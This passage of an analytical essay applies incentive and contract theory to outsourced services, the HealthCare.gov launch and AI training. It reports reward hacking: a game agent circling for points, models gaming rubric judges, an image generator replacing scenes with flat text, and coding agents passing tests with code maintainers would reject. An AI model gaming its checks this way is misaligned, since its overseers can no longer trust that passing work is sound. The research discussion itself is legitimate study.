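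Susarla and colleagues call this a *knowledge interdependency*, meaning that each side needs knowledge the other holds. They argue that it makes some of the provider's work impossible to verify, which creates the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. If the retailer pays for reports delivered on time, the provider has a reason to deliver them without asking about the umbrellas.

They asked whether strong or weak incentives suit such work, and whether the answer depends on how *modular* the interface between client and provider is. With a modular interface, each side knows exactly what it will receive from the other and doesn't need to know how the other produces it. The retailer might send daily sales in a fixed format, with every promotion marked, and get back one figure per product.

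Using data from 154 providers, Susarla and colleagues found support for weak incentives where analytics involved interdependent knowledge. Strong incentives became more desirable as the provider's interfaces became more modular. The result held after they accounted for clients not matching providers with services at random. For instance, a provider that is unusually good at analytics might attract the hardest work and prefer a certain kind of contract.

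In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a clear interface could raise the best reward for measured work by making unmeasured work less valuable. If we ignore risk, the best reward in the earlier example was B₁ − 0.5B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured work is worth to the client. Suppose B₁ is 1 and the unmeasured work is learning about the client's business. If a unit of this learning is worth 2, the best reward is zero. If a clear interface supplies most of what the provider would otherwise have to learn, a unit may be worth only 0.5, and the best reward rises to 0.75.

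A modular interface can also make the work easier to judge. If the retailer marked a promotion and the forecast didn't account for it, the provider is at fault.

This is qualified support for splitting work into checkable pieces. Dividing a service and paying for each part by results can work well if little unstated knowledge has to pass between the parts. The contract-first rule does not include this condition. A sales forecast satisfies the rule because anyone can compare it with next month's sales, but the provider may still need the retailer to explain last month's sales.

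The study examines the contracts that clients and providers chose, which is less direct evidence about quality than a comparison of the finished services. Clients and providers may have chosen weak incentives for other reasons. For example, a provider might refuse to let its income depend on results that a client's messy records could ruin. Interfaces were also not assigned at random. Clients who can describe exactly what should pass between them and a provider may have easier problems, and the correction for matching might not fully remove that difference.

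*Single-Sourcing Versus Multisourcing*, a theoretical paper by Bhattacharya, Gupta and Hasija, compares hiring one software vendor with hiring several. It finds that several vendors are strictly better when the tasks are modular, but only if the performance measure that the client can verify meets a further condition. The model accounts for how closely that measure follows the revenue from the whole project. A client can therefore lose by dividing even modular work if it pays each vendor on a poorly chosen measure.

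### The launch of HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the website where Americans buy health insurance if their state does not run its own marketplace. It opened on 1 October 2013. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2016), which audits the US health department, interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to find out what went wrong.

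The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the department, managed the project. It awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to the Inspector General's companion report, *Federal Marketplace*. CGI Federal built the core of the system, including the application form and the program that determined eligibility. QSSI built the system for creating accounts and a hub that exchanged data with other agencies. Terremark supplied most of the computing capacity.

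The account system failed first. QSSI had planned for far too few users because it didn't know that every visitor would have to go through the system. It thought people could look at insurance plans without an account by using a separate tool, but CMS postponed that tool, which would have required an account anyway. A CMS official compared the result to a one-lane ramp onto a major highway. The blockage also kept engineers from reaching the faults further inside the site, so nobody could tell at first how serious those were.

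Nobody was clearly responsible for making the pieces work together. When investigators asked which division had led the project, staff named four different ones, and some named positions that had been vacant. An adviser had recommended hiring an integrator, but the technical leaders at CMS believed the agency was already filling that role. Few of its staff had experience with a project of this size. Each contractor monitored its own system and could not see the others. CMS never ran a full end-to-end test of the site because the components arrived too late.

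Many of HealthCare.gov's pieces were also faulty on their own, so its problems can't be blamed only on how they fit together. For some operations, the software queried the main database over 100 times when one or two queries should have been enough. A fairly simple component meant to let people open accounts early was itself late, and reviewers found 105 defects in it. The project also had a fixed deadline, uncertain funding and a Supreme Court case that might have changed the law it was meant to implement.

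CMS had signed a cost-plus contract with CGI Federal, as Bajari and Tadelis would advise for such a complex and uncertain job. The contract's estimated value rose from $58 million to $207 million, and CMS had to pay for the hours CGI Federal spent correcting defects. Some CMS staff thought the company should have had more at stake. But CMS was still changing its requirements in 2013, and under a fixed price each change could have led to a new negotiation.

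Cost-plus contracts make changes easy, so the buyer has to limit them and supervise the work. CMS did neither well. The board responsible for approving changes often cancelled its meetings, and staff without authority to change the contract added many tasks to it. Senior officials and project managers received 18 written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. When the agency's leaders asked for a live demonstration a month before the launch, CGI Federal showed them screenshots.

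### Small contracts in sequence

Since 1996, US law has encouraged agencies to buy large computer systems in successive increments, a practice known as *modular contracting*. The increments should follow common standards and work with one another. A small contract limits the loss if a supplier fails, and makes the supplier easier to replace. By using the first increment, the agency also learns what to ask for in the next. This is a practical way to deal with Hart's problem, that the parties can't foresee which qualities will matter.

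HealthCare.gov was built under many contracts, but nobody could buy insurance until the account system, the application form, the eligibility program and the data hub all worked together. The public started using them all on the same day. CGI Federal wrote its software in short rounds, often of two weeks, and intended to test each result. But its managers said CMS often had not settled the requirements when a round began and changed them before it ended. Some of the earliest pieces depended on decisions nobody had made yet.

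An earlier version of the site came closer to the ideal. In 2010, a small team from the health department and the White House built a website where people could browse insurance plans but not buy them. It took three months and cost about $17 million. The department reported that the site ran smoothly and had about 2 million visitors in its first year. The team added premium estimates five months after the site opened.

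Browsing is a much easier service to build than enrolment, so the contrast can't show how much of the difference came from starting small. Some staff thought this early success had led the department to underestimate the full site. A fair test of modular contracting would compare similar systems bought in increments and as a whole, and would count the cost of joining the increments.

### More contractors and a better website

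The repair of HealthCare.gov is better evidence about the effect of the number of pieces, because CMS did not reduce that number. The agency hired separate groups of developers to build replacements for three components, and three companies to run data centres. It also appointed QSSI as integrator and brought the technical teams together in one operations centre, where managers assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. The board that approved changes began to meet daily. The site worked 42% of the time in early November and over 90% at the end of the month, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of March.

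The integrator was only part of the reason for the recovery, since CMS also brought in outside engineers, many more staff and new leaders. Still, the recovery shows that the number of firms building the site can't alone explain why it failed. For the next enrolment period, CMS cut about half of the features its managers had asked for and stopped changing the code more than five weeks before opening, except to fix problems found in testing. This gave the agency time to test how the pieces worked together.

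The evidence from software services also suggests that the connections between the pieces matter more than their number. Strong incentives suit a piece if its boundary is clear and its result depends mainly on the supplier's own work. Weaker incentives are safer if the supplier needs knowledge that others hold or the buyer is likely to change its mind. But they require the buyer to supervise the work, decide on changes promptly and give suppliers a reason to care about the next contract. CMS used weak incentives for the core of HealthCare.gov but did little of this, and it hired CGI Federal without thoroughly reviewing the company's past performance.

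## Do these theories apply to AI systems?

The evidence so far concerns people and firms. People get tired, dislike uncertain incomes and remember how a client treated them, and firms want profits. An AI system may have none of these traits, so the theories apply to it only where they don't depend on those traits.

### What takes the place of pay and effort

Developers train many AI models by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces several answers to a task, and a check gives each answer a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward is the closest counterpart of pay, although it affects behavior by changing the model rather than by giving it something it can use.

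A check that plays no part in training therefore has little in common with pay. If the department only counted the studies in a finished brief, the count would not lead the model to pad the list. Counting would encourage padding if the developer had trained the model on such counts, or if the department asked for ten briefs and kept the one with the most studies.

Computation is the natural counterpart of effort. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, higher rewards came mainly from longer answers. The reward grew with the logarithm of the length, so going from 1,500 to 3,000 tokens (word fragments) added as much as going from 3,000 to 6,000. Effort has similar diminishing returns in the economic models. Training is also limited, so a model trained more on one thing may learn less of another.

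| In the economic models | Closest counterpart in AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay tied to a measure | Reward in training | Good |
| Limited effort | Computation and training | Partial |
| Internalised concern | Values and habits from earlier training | Fairly good |
| Dislike of risk | None | Poor |
| Fixed wage | Leaving a task unrewarded | Loose |
| Bargaining over what the contract omits | The developer changes the reward | Poor |

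AI models' lack of risk aversion does little to weaken these theories. Standard training raises the average reward, so the term for risk drops out of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, but their main argument for weak incentives doesn't need it. An AI model also doesn't need a wage to accept the job, and there is no bargaining because a developer can change the reward without asking the model. The lack of bargaining affects only part of Hart and colleagues' theory, since their contractor cuts too many costs whether or not the two sides renegotiate. If a firm sells the work of its AI agents, the theories apply directly to the firm, which must consider wages, risks and profits.

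The assumption that workers want to save effort is harder to apply to AI. A builder would rather go home early, but an AI model may have no interest of its own in saving computation. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that writes queries for a recommendation system. When the reward covered only the quality of the queries, quality rose from 65.5% to 73.2% and the typical reasoning grew from 52 to 62 tokens. When the developers also penalised length, the model eventually wrote out almost no reasoning, and quality fell to 64.8%. The incentive to save effort came from the reward. Similarly, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests an economic theory of shirking in teams on AI agents in a setting where effort lowers an agent's own payoff.

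However, effort diversion doesn't require laziness, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the home builder shows. A limit on answer length could make an AI model's tasks compete in the same way.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared a reward to a contract that does not cover every situation. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle targets that gave points and never finished the race. The reward suited the situations its designers had foreseen, which did not include this one.

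They argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons as in contracts. Designers can't think of every situation, and working out more of them takes time and money. Some qualities can't be rewarded with known techniques, and designers may leave other gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers, so it may be best to reward speed only weakly.

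But AI systems may lack the unstated expectations that fill the gaps in human contracts. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and later a vase appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the law and customs surrounding the human contract, which act as implied terms. The worker knows without being told that breaking the vase might mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

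A list of such terms would not be enough for the robot, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, few people would worry about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems will need to be able to predict what a community would condemn, and to tend to give those predictions weight.

Language models have probably gained some of the first ability since 2018, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) accept that these models absorb many signals about norms, but still see a gap, for instance when a model recommends a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden. They apply the contract argument to language models but don't test it.

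A model can also learn a norm without giving it much weight. The model writing the insulation brief may well have learned that advice for tenants shouldn't rest on studies of homeowners. But if its developer has trained it intensively to reach twenty studies, what it learned may not affect the list. So the implied terms protect quality only to the extent that a model's internalised concern still influences its work when the reward favours something else.

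### When a reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens without any such concern. In its model, people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources. An AI system is rewarded for only some of these attributes and keeps increasing its reward as far as it can.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The system's reward covers only revenue and engagement.

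| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

The reward helps at first because the system increases attributes that were scarce. After the midpoint, each further gain does more harm than good, and the overall result ends up worse than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two general results. First, if the system settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum there. This need not be disastrous, as the table shows, but the second result gives conditions under which it is. Suppose that moving the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. (Formally, the possible states above any given level of value form a compact set.) If an omitted attribute can also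 fall far enough, any incomplete reward eventually drives the total value below any given level.

These are strong conditions. The system must pursue the reward without limit and give no weight to anything else, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall to a very low value. An insulation brief that ignores tenants is poor, but it can't get much worse than useless. The NeurIPS 2020 conference accepted the paper, but the summary of the paper's reviews includes doubts about whether the results apply to real systems and a comment that the conditions were not very transparent.

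The rise before the fall matters at least as much as the fall, since a developer who stopped at the midpoint would do well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They find that a very capable system pursuing a fixed but imperfect goal tends toward catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

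### Wang and Huang's model

Most AI models do have some internalised concern from earlier training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) includes this concern in a model adapted from Holmstrom and Milgrom's. The model starts from five axioms, which Wang and Huang consider undeniable. Four are that work has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's effort is limited. The fifth concerns tools.

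Let w be what a quality is worth to the principal and r the reward for it. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

rewarded quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unrewarded quality: (1 − λ)w

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the reward in driving the agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ is the weight of internalised concern. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. They don't assume that the agent itself calculates these weights.

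They then prove that every unrewarded quality gets too little effort. To see why, divide the agent's weight on each quality by what the quality is worth. For an unrewarded quality the ratio is 1 − λ, and for a rewarded one it is always higher. Now suppose the agent gave an unrewarded quality at least the ideal amount of effort. The rewarded qualities, with their higher ratios, would then all have to get more than the ideal amount, and the total would exceed the budget. So the agent must give the unrewarded quality less. (This assumes that each quality has diminishing returns and gets at least some effort.)

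The proof is sound, but its result is narrower than the title may suggest. The agent in the model always uses its whole budget of effort, and without any reward it would divide that effort exactly as the principal wants. The model therefore leaves out the reason for rewarding anything, which is that training can make an AI system better at its work. The proof shows that a partial reward distorts how the agent divides its effort, but it can't show that the principal would be better off without one.

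### Two claims that fail in their own equations

Wang and Huang also state, in Corollary 1(b), that if the qualities respond to effort in the same way, any quality with a reward above its worth gets more than the ideal effort. A small example contradicts this. Suppose three qualities are each worth 1, λ is 0.5, and effort e on a quality produces √e of it. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights.

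| Quality | Reward | Agent's weight | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.1 | 22% | 33% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 73% | 33% |
| C | None | 0.5 | 5% | 33% |

Quality A loses a third of its effort even though its reward is above its worth, because B's reward is much larger. When the budget is fixed, only the relative size of the weights matters. A reward below a quality's worth doesn't necessarily lead to too little effort either. If there are only two qualities and the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for one and none for the other, it puts 69% of its effort into the rewarded one.

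This matters for splitting up work because one checkable piece can take effort away from another. In the insulation brief, rewarding the format too generously could weaken the search for sources, even if the reward for sources looks more than adequate by itself.

The second claim concerns tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code. The fifth axiom says that each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent uses it properly, and that some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. With T tools, the number of qualities is therefore at least

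T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If a fifth of them do, 10 tools bring 19 qualities and 100 tools bring 1,090. A developer who adds one check per tool would cover 53% of the qualities in the first case and 9% in the second. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage falls toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, and this follows from their axiom.

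They also conclude that reward hacking becomes worse without bound. This conclusion depends on distortion always growing as coverage falls, for which they cite their earlier proof. But that proof shows only that some distortion exists, and doesn't compare different levels of coverage.

Suppose again that each quality is worth 1, λ is 0.5, and the developer rewards a single quality. The table shows the share of the possible value that the principal loses as the number of qualities grows, first with the reward fixed at 3 and then with a reward of 1.5 times the number of qualities.

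| Number of qualities | Coverage | Loss, reward fixed at 3 | Loss, growing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 51% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 83% |

With a fixed reward, adding tools raises the loss a little at first, but then the loss almost disappears. This happens because the agent has some concern for each of the 99 unrewarded qualities, and together those concerns outweigh the single reward. Adding checks along with the tools gives a similar pattern. With one check per tool, a reward of 3 for each check, and a fifth of the pairs interacting, the loss is 14% with 10 tools, 18% with 20 and 4% with 1,000. Wang and Huang are right only if the rewards grow as coverage shrinks or the agent's concern doesn't extend to the new qualities.

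### Do reward weights grow as coverage shrinks?

That depends on why coverage shrinks. It may shrink because the developer stops rewarding some qualities. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so removing some criteria increases the weight of the others. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by the spread of the rewards. A reward based on few criteria therefore pushes the model about as hard overall as one based on many.

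In Wang and Huang's equations, dropping criteria makes the distortion worse. Suppose there are ten criteria and a total reward of 10. The principal loses nothing if the reward covers all ten equally. The loss is 11% if the same total goes to only five of them, 29% if it goes to two and 45% if it goes to one.

Adding a tool is different, because the job gains new qualities but the algorithm doesn't increase the rewards for the old ones. However, a developer might train the model for longer to teach it the new tools, and longer training against the same checks could reduce the weight it gives to qualities that aren't checked. If that weight fell to zero and only one quality were rewarded, the loss would be 29% for a job with 2 qualities, 68% for 10 and 90% for 100. The model may also never have learned to give weight to a quality that arises only when two new tools are used together.

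Wang and Huang propose a direct test in which researchers give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that no check covers. They have not reported any results.

### Experiments that reward one quality and measure others

Most studies of AI training don't measure enough to show whether effort has shifted from one quality to another. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any of these qualities other than the one they were trying to improve.

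*DrawScore* (2026), one of the clearest experiments, trained a model to produce three-dimensional computer-aided designs and varied the reward. Rewarding only whether the output was valid made more of the outputs valid, but their shapes became less accurate than before the training. Training that model further with a reward for matching the engineering drawing improved every measure of its shapes.

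The same thing can happen with pictures. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026) describes an image generator that was rewarded only for making the text in its images legible. It scored 0.98 on that measure, but often replaced the scene the user had asked for with large letters on a flat background. The researchers then did a separate training run with three measures of image quality in the reward.

Longer lists of criteria don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. To separate mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric, they compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. When the training judge was good, the panel agreed that the model met the rubric better after training. But judges who compared the answers without the rubric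 preferred the ones from before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise.

Yang and Guo's team tracked the decline over time. On medical questions that the model had not trained on, the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped about 22 points from its peak. This resembles the rise and fall in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, although part of it occurred because the training judge accepted answers it should have rejected.

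Other experiments found little conflict between qualities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers and measured its *calibration*, or how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. On new kinds of questions, the average gap between the two grew from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding a reward for calibration reduced the gap to 0.21, and accuracy on those questions was slightly higher than with the correctness reward alone. On the questions used in training, accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. So calibration suffered because it wasn't rewarded, not because it conflicted much with accuracy. The model trained only on correctness was right 54% of the time on new questions, and a gap of 0.46 is what it would have if it always claimed to be certain.

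Rewarding only calibration isn't safe either, since accuracy stagnated or fell under that approach in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). But combining two rewards often works well. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) reports that adding a reward for code quality improved it, according to both the quality measure and human judges, without making the code less correct.

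Sometimes a quality holds up even when it isn't rewarded. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a video model trained to solve mazes and other puzzles, with rewards for correct solutions. A measure of video quality improved or stayed about the same on four kinds of maze, but fell from 94.1% to 73.0% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The source of the reward can also matter more than what the reward leaves out. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), one small language model scored 29.2 on a test of following instructions before this training. Training with one kind of reward for general quality lowered the score to 26.9, while two other kinds raised it to about 33.

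These results don't fit a model in which rewards simply determine how a fixed amount of effort is divided. Of the studies here, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested this most directly, in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two language models to draw diagrams of business processes, using 48 combinations of rewards and other settings. The rewards covered correct notation, readability and faithfulness to the description, with equal weights or with extra weight on one of them. In Wang and Huang's equations, a larger reward for a quality always increases the effort spent on it. But equal weights worked best in the experiment, and extra weight on a quality failed to improve it and sometimes made the model produce much the same poor diagram repeatedly.

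Competition for effort also seems unlikely to explain some of the clearest losses. An image generator normally takes the same number of steps whether it draws a street scene or a flat background, so producing legible text didn't take computation away from the scene. The flat background made the text easier to read. Kadam found a similar pattern in code, where some models trained on a single automatic measure of quality learned to write trivial programs. This pattern is closer to the contractor's harmful savings in the model by Hart and colleagues.

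The distinction affects what a developer should do. More computation would help if the tasks were competing for it, but it wouldn't stop a model from drawing flat backgrounds. Giving the text and the scene to separate models might not help either, if the model responsible for the text could still choose the background. Adding the missing quality to the reward did work in several of these experiments, but only because the researchers had a way to measure it. Nobody has a measure nearly as good for the soundness of a policy brief.

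Kadam's own tests suggest that choosing among finished drafts carries a milder form of the same risk. A program generated several versions of code and picked the best, partly with an automatic analyser. The chosen code usually matched or beat the results of more elaborate methods, even on qualities the program did not select for. But with two of the models, the chosen code passed fewer hidden tests as the number of drafts grew.

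Most of the training experiments used small models, often with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and measured the unrewarded qualities with other automatic scores or AI judges. They also rewarded whole answers, designs or images. None compared a model trained on one large task with one trained on the same task in separately rewarded pieces.

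## How far does AI work that passes its checks fall short as a whole?

In software projects, unlike in most of the training experiments, people routinely judge what the automatic tests leave out. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the changed code, and a change passes if every result matches the expected one. A *maintainer*, one of the people in charge of a project, also judges whether the change follows the project's conventions, alters only what it needs to, includes useful tests and will be easy to build on.

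Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example of working code that a maintainer would refuse. They work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. The task was to make a program print all its warnings through one new function. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the current output can't detect the problem. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

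### How often maintainers refuse code that passes

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often maintainers' judgements differ from test results. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which an AI agent writes a change and hidden tests check whether it works. METR hired four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems and decide whether they would *merge* each one, meaning accept it into the project's main code. The changes came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, up to Sonnet 4.5.

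Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. It didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated test score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests, and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. A principal who accepted every change that passed would therefore end up with about 24 unacceptable ones for every 100 issues.

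These figures count every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have refused. This seems reasonable, because the maintainers also looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. When METR also counted a change as acceptable if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready, the results were very similar, so the maintainers weren't just objecting to finishing touches.

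### Why the maintainers refused it

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest didn't properly solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. More thorough tests could have caught many of the changes that broke other code or left the problem unsolved, but code quality is much harder to test automatically.

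The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality.

Two models can also get similar test results but be judged differently by maintainers. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was much weaker. METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 39 minutes based on the tests but 2 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 50 minutes and 8 minutes. These estimates are rough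 because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

The gap may have been growing. Adjusted acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this result is fragile. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

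METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt. When a human programmer's change is too long-winded, the maintainer usually comments and the programmer shortens it. Many of the 47 human changes had probably been revised this way. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. In other respects, the study's rules favored the models. For example, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for.

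METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 was a smaller forerunner of this study, with 18 tasks from two projects and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. Researchers reviewed 15 of the changes and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and they estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task.

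All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Poor documentation and formatting were about as common among the changes that passed as among those that failed. If this held in a larger sample, a principal could infer almost nothing about documentation or formatting from a pass.

### When the tests are wrong

An automated score can also be too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' scores had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are faulty. Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so they rejected working code. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code could pass. Human reviewers named this second fault as the most common one in 9% of the benchmark's tasks.

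The 24-point gap is therefore specific to the tests METR used. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that rejected valid solutions, which helps explain why METR found so few such rejections. Stricter tests could shrink or even reverse the gap without any change in the quality of the code.

### Models of late 2026

The newest model METR tested dates from the autumn of 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The best evidence on newer ones comes from Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, which is meant to turn a maintainer's judgement into criteria. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria include ordinary tests, limits on which files the agent may change, and questions about style for an AI judge. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should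 fail. A change that breaks any rule the maintainer considers essential scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. On this version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. Because a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero and no change can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must have met all the essential criteria.

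So the newer models still often fall short of what maintainers want, on tasks chosen to be difficult. But a change can also score zero for failing an ordinary test, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean a 54.5-point gap between tests and judgement. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. The research group Epoch AI lists scores too, but its *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't independent confirmation.

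The weakness METR found in AI-written tests in 2025 may have largely disappeared. *Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) compared individual tests by four methods and found that Claude's were about as good as people's. But Claude decided when to write a test, and the study doesn't show whether it wrote enough of them. Having too few tests was part of the problem METR found.

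FrontierCode also shows how a matter of a maintainer's taste and experience, such as how to write multi-line warnings, can become an explicit criterion. But a maintainer had to anticipate that mistake, or see a model make it, before writing the rule. Writing such criteria takes 40 hours per task, far longer than it takes to do most of the work they would check.

### What happens after a project accepts the code

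Much AI code falls short, but the evidence is mixed on whether it causes trouble in the projects that accept it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 changes proposed by people and by five companies' agents between December 2024 and July 2025. It followed 26,283 of the merged changes for 90 days to see whether the projects *reverted*, or undid, them.

| Author | Share merged | Share of merged changes reverted |
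|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

Compared with changes written by people, projects reverted Codex's about half as often and Devin's somewhat more often. The other three agents' revert rates did not differ significantly from people's. Agents' changes were less likely than people's to contain a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code (2.9% against 4.6%). Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, and its changes were much larger, with a median of 495 lines compared with 52 for people's.

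This doesn't show that Codex wrote better code than programmers did. Users chose which agent to use and what to ask of it, so they may have given Codex simpler jobs. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages that programmers attach to their changes, which misses cases where someone rewrote bad code without saying so.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed each line of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They found no significant difference between agents' and people's lines in how often later changes altered or removed them. But bug fixes altered the agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than people's. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. People made more than half of the fixes to the agents' code.

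Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more upkeep, relative to people's, in projects that merged more changes without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes was associated with about 6% more relative upkeep. One possible explanation is that reviewers catch faults that tests miss, but projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways.

### Building on code that passes the same tests

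Field studies can't easily separate the quality of the code from the difficulty of the job. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) separated the two with an experiment in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They removed the contents of some functions from real projects and had an agent fill them in. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the original functions. Then they gave an agent a further task in the same project, once with the agent's version and once with the human original.

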